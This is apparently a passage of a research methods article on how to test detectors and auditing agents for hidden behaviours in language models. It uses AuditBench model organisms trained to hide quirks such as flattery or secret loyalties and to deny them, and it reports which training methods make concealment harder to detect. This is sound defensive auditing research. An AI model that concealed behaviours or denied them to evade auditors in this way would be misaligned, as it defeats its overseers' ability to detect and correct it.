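For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to Russia's interests. They instilled each behaviour with either chat transcripts that demonstrate it or synthetic documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either supervised fine-tuning on examples of good concealment or Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which also used confessions as examples of what to avoid. The combinations give 56 models. An investigating agent with various tools tried to name each model's behaviour.

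Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on models that had learned from documents and had supervised training against confession, but in only 22.2% on models that had learned from transcripts and had KTO training. Tools that read or alter activations raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easier group. They made almost no difference on the transcript models with supervised training and lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 points on the KTO models. On the hardest group, nine of the twelve added tools did worse than ordinary conversation.

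The way the tools were developed may partly explain this. Sheshadri and colleagues refined them on 12 models that covered both ways of instilling a behaviour but only the supervised method of training against confession. The KTO models were therefore a family the tools had not been refined on, which makes them the fairer test of whether the tools generalize.

Methods that compare two models have had similar trouble. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* subtracts the original model's weights from the altered model's and keeps only the dominant direction of each difference. On AuditBench, this improved results substantially for models trained on documents, but results stayed near the baseline for those trained on transcripts. By contrast, *WaXup* (2026), which trains a tool to make models describe their own hidden behaviour, had its largest gains on the transcript models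 (5.1 and 7.3 percentage points, compared with 3.7 on document models with supervised training against confession).

Szablewski and colleagues compared organisms that show each quirk at matched rates. The ranking of training methods by ease of detection changed with the quirk, the detector and sometimes the base model. Even new training data for the same quirk generally made it harder to detect. They also trained students on the outputs of existing organisms, using a different base model for each student. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, identified the quirk in 41.1% of tests on the directly trained organisms but only 16.3% of tests on the students.

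One earlier finding also failed to replicate. Minder and colleagues found that mixing unrelated text into the training data weakened the traces of fine-tuning. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, Szablewski and colleagues found that mixing made detection substantially harder in two, made it substantially easier in two, and left it about the same in four.

To measure how high a score could get by chance, they applied the judge for each quirk to the organisms with the other two quirks. If the cake judge detects cakes in a model obsessed with submarines, it is picking up noise or something common to all the organisms. Any collection with several target traits can provide this control without any additional training.

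Part of the variation between methods may come from damage to the models. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 19 of the same organisms and found that the logit lens, which translates activations into words, revealed more about the quirk in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.76). They also trained their own organisms with biases in medical reasoning, and the direction of the correlation depended on the bias. Models with a racial bias revealed more if they had kept more medical knowledge, whereas models with a gender bias revealed less if they had kept more of their chat quality. These are correlations, so the damage may not be the cause. But if a construction method damages all its models in the same way, they share a confound, and adding more organisms built that way would not remove it.

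### Holding out a whole family

A detector needs a threshold above which it reports a difference. If researchers choose the threshold using all the families, they can't tell whether it would work on a new family. In leave-one-family-out testing, they set aside one family, choose the threshold using the others, apply it unchanged to the family they set aside, and repeat this for each family.

With Chen and colleagues' two base models, a threshold set on one can fail on the other. If the threshold is the largest distance between reruns, it is 0.0257 on Llama. Every rerun distance on Qwen is larger, so the Llama threshold would falsely indicate a training difference between any two Qwen runs of the same recipe. The Qwen threshold, 0.0381, happens to work on Llama. Raw distances evidently don't transfer between these families, which is unsurprising because their dictionaries differ.

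Dividing distances by the largest rerun distance in each family puts Qwen and Llama on a similar scale. The fine-tuned models are 1.5 to 1.6 times that distance from the original on Qwen and 1.7 to 1.8 times on Llama. This method requires separate reruns for each new family.

The held-out family must not influence any choice about the detector, not just the threshold. *Escalate or Close* (2026), a study of detectors for attacks on websites, excludes each held-out type of attack from training, recalibration and the setting of all thresholds. It also notes that a pretrained detector's pretraining data may have included the held-out type. The same problem could arise for an auditing agent if its language model's training data described a well-known model organism.

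Holding out too little can make a detector look general when it is not. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) tested probes for rule violations on two families of datasets, one about regulatory compliance and one about safety. Within their own datasets, the probes had an AUC of 0.78 to 0.98, where 0.5 is chance. With a whole family held out, the average fell to 0.552 for probes trained on compliance and tested on safety, and to 0.476 in the other direction. Results in that second direction varied widely, with an AUC of 0.784 on one compliance dataset but 0.294 on finance questions and 0.314 on law questions, where the probe usually ranked violations below acceptable cases. Reversing its output would have helped on those questions, but knowing to do so would have required examples from the new family.

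The result may depend on how the families are divided, so it helps to try more than one division. *Honest Fusion Evaluation for Cross-Domain Deepfake Detection* (2026) repeated its analysis with broader and narrower families of datasets. Choosing among detectors separately for each input gave no significant benefit under any of three reasonable divisions. An apparent benefit returned only when the families were so narrow that closely related data fell on both sides of a division.

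Some detectors do replicate across families. *Richness Is Not Evenness* (2026) studied language models trained repeatedly on their own output and held out each family (GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and SmolLM2) in turn. The average AUC was 0.935, compared with 0.855 for a score based only on the number of rounds of training. However, the analysis covered only three families, and the researchers added it after the main study.

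### When a detector works in some families only

A detector may fail in some families because their models lack the target property. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench organisms based on Qwen3-14B, and only seven passed. To pass, an organism had to show its documented behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and the lower end of the 95% interval for the increase over the original model's rate had to exceed 20 percentage points.

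Noise can also make a detector appear to work in one family but not another. CleanScore gave a clear result in SmolLM2 and an inconclusive one in Qwen, but Qwen's estimate was larger, so the results are not evidence that the detector works in only one family. Showing that families differ requires testing the difference between their effects, not comparing a significant result with a nonsignificant one.

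If the split is real, the features shared by the successful families suggest what the detector responds to. Several tools do better on AuditBench models trained on documents, which describe the hidden behaviour at length. A tool that detects only the subject of the training data would show the same pattern. The laboratory could test this with a confound-only pair, by training a model on the same number of documents reporting that evaluators had looked for the behaviour and not found it. If the resulting model behaves normally but the tool still names the behaviour, the tool is detecting the subject of the documents.

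A detector that passes this test may still be useful within its range if its results are reported separately for each family. An average over all 56 AuditBench models would depend on how many models from each family the benchmark contains. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that nobody knows which family most resembles a future model with a real hidden behaviour.

A detector that works in every family tested may still fail in many others if few families were tested. If it works in four families out of four, and these are independent draws from all the families it might be used on, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of families where it fails is 53%. Ten out of ten would lower that limit to 26%.

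## Interpreting the full set of controls

A researcher has to read the controls together. A detector may replicate across families but respond just as strongly to seed-only pairs, or it may pass every negative control only because it never responds to anything. In this table, "yes" means that the detector reports a difference, using a threshold fixed in advance.

| Positive control | Seed-only pairs | Confound-only pairs | Variant pair | Conclusion |
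|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | Yes | The detector responds to the target property, or to a confound that no control contains |
| Yes | No | Yes, but less | Yes | The confound explains part of the score, and the target property may explain the rest |
| Yes | No | Yes, equally | Yes | The confound is enough to explain the score |
| Yes | Yes, equally | Any | Yes | Run-to-run variation is enough to explain the score |
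| Yes | No | No | No | The detector found nothing, and the target effect may be absent or too small |
| Yes | No | Yes | No | The target and confound effects may cancel, or the control has a larger dose of the confound |
| No | No | No | No | Nothing follows, because the detector may be broken |
| No | No | No | Yes | The positive control may lack its trait, which needs checking first |

Even the best pattern, in the top row, leaves two explanations open. Finding that another difference is enough to explain the score does not show that the detector ignores the target property, since a detector whose score saturates can respond to both.

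### Why no response is not evidence of absence

Chen and colleagues' reinforcement-learning runs fit the fifth row. All five GRPO models were inside their rerun band, although the same method clearly detected supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Yet GRPO had changed the model's behaviour: on 100 held-out function-calling tasks, their first GRPO run raised accuracy from 53% to about 89%, with a 95% interval for the gain of 21 to 50 percentage points. They later deleted the model from that run, so it is not one of the five, but it was inside the band in their earlier analysis. SFT raised accuracy by only 11 points, with an interval that includes zero.

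Comparing contrasts with the rerun band can also miss a change that all the runs share. Suppose every GRPO run replaces the same 100 edges of the graph, plus 100 others of its own. Each run then differs from the original model in 200 edges. Any two runs also differ in 200 edges, because each has 100 changes that the other lacks. Every contrast with the original model would therefore look like run-to-run variation, even though half of each run's change is a consistent effect of training. Without any shared change, the contrasts would be about half as large as the distances between runs. The GRPO contrasts were almost as large as those distances. Under this simple model, that is consistent with a substantial shared effect but doesn't prove one, since edges close to the cutoff may enter or leave the graph in any comparison.

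Another weakness of the GRPO band is that its runs varied in length from 100 to 300 steps, and one used a different reward. This variation widens the band, which makes a detection more convincing but also makes a real effect more likely to fall inside the band and be missed.

Chen and colleagues also repeated the measurement on 500 function-calling prompts, the kind of text that GRPO had trained on. They again detected no effect from GRPO, but they also detected none from SFT, the positive control. The distances between reruns varied about 25 times as much as on ordinary text, with a standard deviation of 0.0403 instead of 0.0016. Two standard deviations was therefore 0.081, while SFT had shifted the graph by only 0.025 on ordinary text. SFT differed from the GRPO reruns by 16 standard deviations on ordinary text and by one on the function-calling prompts. This is the seventh row of the table,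 and Chen and colleagues draw no conclusion about GRPO from it.

### What an equivalence test would add

An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out every effect large enough to matter, whereas an ordinary significance test checks whether they rule out an effect of zero. The researcher first chooses a margin *δ*, the smallest effect of interest, and concludes that the target effect *T* is negligible only if the 90% confidence interval for *T* lies entirely between −*δ* and *δ*. This is equivalent to running two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against −*δ* and one against *δ*.

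Suppose four target runs score 0.3 higher on average than four confound-only runs, with a standard error of 0.5. The 90% interval is −0.7 to 1.3. The laboratory can conclude that any effect is negligible if its margin is 2, but not if it is 1. If the standard error were 3, the interval would be −5.5 to 6.1. The ordinary test would be nonsignificant in both cases, but only the more precise experiment provides useful evidence about whether an effect is absent.

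Chen and colleagues registered an equivalence analysis of four GRPO runs at step 300, including the margin, before they had all the results. One run never reached step 300. Among the other three, the average distance from the original model and the average distance between runs were both 0.0373. With only three runs, both averages are imprecise estimates, and the researchers did not claim equivalence.

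A weak positive control gives a sensible margin. If the detector has to find models trained on 1,000 virology papers, the laboratory can train some models on that many papers, measure the detector's response, and set *δ* below it. The laboratory has to choose *δ* before seeing the interval, because afterwards it could always pick a margin wide enough to contain it.

### A known effect that an audit mostly missed

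An equivalence test puts an upper bound on a detector's response, which may be much smaller than the underlying property. CleanScore, the contamination audit that compares a model's accuracy on questions as published with its accuracy on reworded versions, shows how large the difference can be. Opoku and Banahene audited five open models on two benchmarks and found no result that met their rule for claiming exposure. They then deliberately contaminated other models to learn how informative such a null result is.

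They fine-tuned four models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, using four seeds for each. The training data included the published wording of 100 of the 200 mathematics questions in the audit. The other 100 questions served as controls, because fine-tuning can raise or lower overall accuracy. Each effect below is the change in accuracy on the leaked questions minus the change on the controls, in percentage points.

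| Model | Published wording | Paraphrases not in training | Gap the audit can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24.3 | 15.4 | 8.9 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 12.5 | 4.0 | 8.5 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 46.0 | 36.1 | 9.9 |
| StableLM-2-1.6B | 18.0 | 21.3 | −3.3 |
| Average | 25.2 | 19.2 | 6.0 |

The models had mostly learned the questions, not just their wording. On average, 19.2 of the 25.2 points carried over to paraphrases, so the audit could not detect about 76% of the effect (95% interval 50% to 113%). The interval can exceed 100% because the gain on paraphrases can be larger than the gain on the original wording, as it was for StableLM, where the visible gap had the wrong sign. More seeds would barely narrow the interval, since every run uses the same 200 questions. These are small models with a concentrated leak, so the share could be quite different in a large model trained on each question once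 among trillions of tokens.

On ARC, a multiple-choice science benchmark, the audit failed to detect leaked questions because its new versions reword the question but keep the answer options. After Opoku and Banahene leaked questions together with the text of the right option, accuracy rose by 49 points on the published version and 51 on the reworded one, so the audit's gap was −2 points. When they also reworded the options, about 20 points of the gain remained.

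The first attempt at this ARC experiment shows why a positive control needs its own check. The leaked answers were letters ("Answer: A."), but the scoring compared the probabilities of the option texts. Training loss fell from 1.01 to 0.16, which suggested that the model had learned the material, but accuracy on the leaked questions dropped. A preregistered check required a gain of at least five points over the controls, and the result was −22. Without that check, the null result could have been mistaken for evidence that the audit misses contamination, even though the experiment had planted no contamination that could raise the measured accuracy.

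### Allowing for a mismatch between control and target

To allow for a control with the wrong dose of the confound, CleanScore uses a sensitivity interval.

In CleanScore, the observed gap Δ is the sum of an exposure effect *τ* and an ordinary wording effect *b*<sub>B</sub>, which arises if the new wordings happen to be harder. Opoku and Banahene estimate the wording effect from a control bank of questions that have never been public. The effect there, *b*<sub>C</sub>, may differ from the one in the benchmark, so they assume

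|*b*<sub>B</sub> − *b*<sub>C</sub>| ≤ *ρ*

where *ρ* is the mismatch radius. If Δ has the confidence interval [*L*<sub>Δ</sub>, *U*<sub>Δ</sub>] and *b*<sub>C</sub> has [*L*<sub>C</sub>, *U*<sub>C</sub>], the interval for *τ* is

[*L*<sub>Δ</sub> − *U*<sub>C</sub> − *ρ*, *U*<sub>Δ</sub> − *L*<sub>C</sub> + *ρ*]

Each end of the interval assumes the worst case for all three quantities. For 95% coverage overall, each of the two component intervals needs 97.5% coverage, because either could miss its true value.

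For Phi-3-mini on the mathematics benchmark, the 97.5% intervals are about −0.022 to 0.058 for Δ and −0.048 to 0.064 for *b*<sub>C</sub>. With a radius of 0.02, the lower end for *τ* is −0.022 − 0.064 − 0.02 = −0.106, and the upper end is 0.058 + 0.048 + 0.02 = 0.126. This interval for *τ* was the narrowest of the ten in the audit. Almost half of its width comes from the control bank, because the bank had only 60 questions compared with the audit's 200.

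Opoku and Banahene claim exposure only if both the ordinary interval and the sensitivity interval exclude zero, which makes real effects harder to detect. In simulations, this rule detected a ten-point advantage in 5% of mathematics audits and 11% of ARC audits, whereas the ordinary interval alone detected it in 96% and 100%. But treating the control as exact is worse. Ignoring the uncertainty in *b*<sub>C</sub> makes SmolLM2 appear to have an exposure effect of 5 to 15 points on ARC, which comes entirely from a noisy estimate on 40 control questions.

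The same formula works for any signed detector score. Suppose the interval for model F's score is 6 to 10 and the interval for the confound-only model P is 2 to 4. With *ρ* = 1, the virology effect lies between 6 − 4 − 1 = 1 and 10 − 2 + 1 = 9. The lower end reaches zero at *ρ* = 2, so the conclusion that the effect is positive holds only if the confound effects in P and F differ by less than 2. If the laboratory removed five percentage points of academic prose for P instead of the seven missing from F, and P's score of about 3 grows in proportion to the amount removed, P would understate the confound effect in F by about 1.2. This is less than 2, so the conclusion would still hold.

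A radius that is too small gives false confidence. In one of Opoku and Banahene's simulations, where the true mismatch was 0.05, the interval contained the right answer 44.5% of the time with a radius of zero, 93.1% with 0.025 and almost always with 0.05. They therefore rule out choosing the radius *ρ* based on the result it gives, and they report a range of values fixed before the audit.

### Fitting a null distribution to many controls

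With many negative controls, a researcher can estimate how much confounds typically shift a score instead of assuming a limit. Epidemiologists call this empirical calibration. They run the same analysis on many treatments or outcomes for which no effect is plausible, and use the spread of the results as the null distribution. For example, *Risk of aortic aneurysm and dissection following exposure to fluoroquinolones* used 38 substances with no causal link to the disease, including vitamin C and a common antihistamine. *Causal models and causal modelling in obesity* credits Schuemie and colleagues (2014) with introducing empirical calibration for p-values.

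The usual version, as *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* sets it out, assumes that the biases in the controls follow a normal distribution with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. A new estimate *x* with standard error *s* then has the one-sided p-value

*p* = 1 − Φ[(*x* − *μ*) / √(*σ*² + *s*²)]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The mean corrects for a typical bias, and *σ* allows for biases that vary from one comparison to the next.

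The correction can be large. In *Psychological stress documentation and subsequent risk of chronic inflammatory skin diseases*, 10 of 22 negative controls were significant at a threshold of 0.00625, compared with about 0.14 expected by chance. After calibration, none were significant. This is weaker evidence for the calibration than it seems, because the same 22 controls supplied the null distribution. A stricter check would leave out each control in turn and calibrate it against the rest.

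For a detector, the negative controls would be confound-only pairs. Suppose twelve of them have biases with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.5, and a variant pair scores 8 with a standard error of 1. An uncalibrated test would put the score eight standard errors from zero. Calibration gives (8 − 3) / √(1.5² + 1²) = 2.8, and a p-value of 0.003. This p-value assumes that the biases are normally distributed, which twelve pairs are too few to verify. If the researcher uses only the rank of the new score among the controls, the lowest possible p-value is 1/13, or 0.077.

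Calibration also assumes that the new pair's bias comes from the same distribution as the controls' biases. *Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios* (Hwang, Quiroz and Gallego, 2022) tested this on simulated medical data, usually with five negative controls. Calibration brought 95% confidence intervals closer to their nominal coverage in most scenarios, mainly when the bias came from an unmeasured confounder, but it did not reliably remove bias from the estimate. Controls that lacked the relevant confounder helped only slightly. Twelve pairs that differ in academic prose would likewise help little with a confound such as answer length.

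### What passing every control leaves open

Chen and colleagues' SFT result is about as well controlled as any in model diffing. It exceeded the rerun band in every run and replicated on a second base model. When they replaced the trained sparse autoencoder with random directions, SFT still differed from the GRPO reruns by 16.4 standard deviations, compared with 15.9 for the trained autoencoder. The detection is therefore real, but because random directions worked about as well, it is not evidence that the trained autoencoder's features are the right way to describe the change.

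They also registered a causal test of whether the changed features function differently after training. From the layer-14 features, they selected those with edges only in the SFT model's graph ("SFT features") and those with edges only in the original model's graph ("original features"). On 4,816 new prompts, they replaced each set's activations with those from another prompt and measured Δ, the shift in the model's next-word probabilities. They compared each shift with the shift from doing the same to random features that were active about as often.

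If SFT had made its own features more important, this interaction would be positive:

*J* = [Δ(SFT model, SFT features) − Δ(SFT model, original features)] − [Δ(original model, SFT features) − Δ(original model, original features)]

The subtraction removes any importance the features have in both models. Chen and colleagues repeated the test with three graph sizes, which they call edge budgets.

| Edges kept | SFT features in SFT model, relative to random | Original features in original model, relative to random | *J* (95% interval) |
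|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 37 times | 0.3 times | Not interpreted |
| 5,000 | 22 times | 2.0 times | −0.027 (−0.033 to −0.022) |
| 10,000 | 12 times | 7.9 times | −0.016 (−0.022 to −0.011) |

The SFT features clearly mattered to the output, though a few prompts inflate the averages (at 10,000 edges, the ratio is 12 for means but 3.5 for medians). At two budgets the interaction was negative, so the SFT features, relative to the original features, mattered slightly less in the SFT model than in the original model. At the smallest budget, the original features had less effect than random ones, and the registered rules did not allow an interpretation. Chen and colleagues therefore claim that SFT changed which features are active together, but not that it changed the model's mechanism. Controls can show that a detector responds to a training difference, but testing a claim about how the model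 works requires intervening in the model.

### A design with 24 fine-tuning runs

An invented experiment shows how the parts fit together. A laboratory wants to know whether a detector responds to training on virology. The detector compares each fine-tuned model with its original and returns a signed score. The laboratory uses two base models from different developers, with different papers for each, and trains twelve models per family:

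- four target runs on virology papers
- four confound-only runs on geology papers of similar length and style
- four plain reruns on ordinary web text.

All 24 have different seeds. A public biomedical version of each base model provides a positive control without extra training.

If virology papers affect the score no differently from geology papers, the eight target and confound-only runs in a family are interchangeable, and each of the 70 ways to choose four of them is equally likely to give the four highest scores. The laboratory predicted that the target runs would score higher, so the lowest possible one-sided p-value is 1/70, or 0.014, reached when all four target runs outscore all four confound-only runs. If the families are independent, the probability that both reach this result by chance is 1/70 × 1/70 = 1/4900.

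The laboratory registers this decision rule before training:

1. Continue only if, in both families, the positive control scores above every plain rerun and the target models do better than the confound-only models on a virology exam.
2. Claim a response to virology if the target runs exceed the confound-only runs with a one-sided *p* of at most 0.025 in each family.
3. Otherwise, claim that any response is negligible if the 90% interval for the difference lies between −2 and 2 in each family.
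4. Report any other result as inconclusive.

Both families pass the first step, and the scores are:

| Family | Target | Confound-only | Plain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.1, 8.4, 7.9, 8.8 | 4.2, 3.6, 5.0, 4.4 | 0.3, −0.5, 0.8, 0.1 |
| B | 6.2, 5.1, 3.9, 5.6 | 3.1, 4.3, 2.7, 3.5 | 0.4, −0.2, 0.6, 0.0 |

In family A, every target run is above every confound-only run, so *p* = 1/70. In family B, one target run (3.9) is below one confound-only run (4.3). Swapping those two runs would increase the difference, so two of the 70 divisions give a difference at least as large as the real one. That makes *p* = 2/70 = 0.029, which narrowly misses the threshold. The average difference in B is 1.8, with a 90% interval of 0.6 to 3.0, so the laboratory can't call the response negligible either. The result is inconclusive under the registered rule.

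The results support a response in family A but leave family B unresolved. An ordinary t-test on family B gives a one-sided *p* of about 0.01, but the laboratory would be choosing that test because the registered one failed. The laboratory could also pool the families by shuffling labels within each and adding the two differences. Only 2 of the 4,900 arrangements reach the observed total, so *p* = 0.0004. However, this test rejects only the claim that the detector responds to virology in neither family, and most of the evidence comes from family A. To investigate family B further, the laboratory could train eight new models and analyze them separately, and check whether the run that scored 3.9 also did badly on the virology exam.

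Near misses like this are likely with so few runs. If scores are normally distributed and the true difference is twice the standard deviation between runs, the target runs separate completely in a given family 49% of the time and in both families 24% of the time. With a difference of three standard deviations, these figures rise to 83% and 69%.

All eight geology models score far above the plain reruns, so academic prose accounts for about half of the target score in family A and more than half in B. An auditor who set a threshold from plain reruns would wrongly flag every model trained on geology papers as trained on virology. Even if the result in B had been clear, the detector would be useful only alongside a matched comparison.

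### Cost, unknown confounds and tuning

Most laboratories can afford fine-tuning controls. Chen and colleagues estimate that the first version of their study used about 35 GPU-hours, although this may not include the original GRPO training.

The objection is strongest for pretraining, because its cost rises steeply with model size. Reusing public runs helps. Chang and colleagues made their 150 models from 75 that the DataDecide project had already pretrained. If no reruns exist and researchers can't afford to make them, they can still report that two particular models differ, but they can't attribute the difference to the recipe. Developers could help by releasing a second run. Chen and colleagues looked for one from the DPO stage of Tulu 3, a public post-training pipeline, but its developers had released only one DPO model.

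Unknown confounds are a harder problem, because no list of controls is complete. Chen and colleagues almost trained on data that contained one. Their DPO data paired a correct function call with a rejected answer, and the registered plan required only that the two differ. All 900 pairs met that condition, but every rejected answer was a long passage of reasoning with no valid call. The rejected answers averaged 400 characters, compared with 76 for the correct calls. A model trained on these pairs would have learned to prefer one format rather than correct answers. The researchers noticed the problem before training any of the seeded runs and rebuilt the data.

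Reading the data is therefore as useful as another statistical test, and varied families also help. The size of the effect limits the remaining explanations. In family A, the target runs averaged 4.25 higher than the confound-only runs, so a hidden confound would have to add that much to the virology models and nothing to the geology models.

Developers can also tune a detector until it passes. If a useless detector has a 1/70 chance of passing in one family, and a team tries 50 unrelated versions, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − (69/70)<sup>50</sup>, or 51%. Requiring both families reduces this to about 1%. In practice, though, each revision uses what the team learned from the last failure, so a detector can come to fit the particular geology papers in the controls.

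The best protection is to withhold one family from the developers until the detector is final, then run the detector on that family once. The lowest possible p-value in that family is still 1/70, no matter how many versions the team tried on the other family. If the detector fails and the team revises it, the withheld family becomes development data, and the next version must be tested on a new family.
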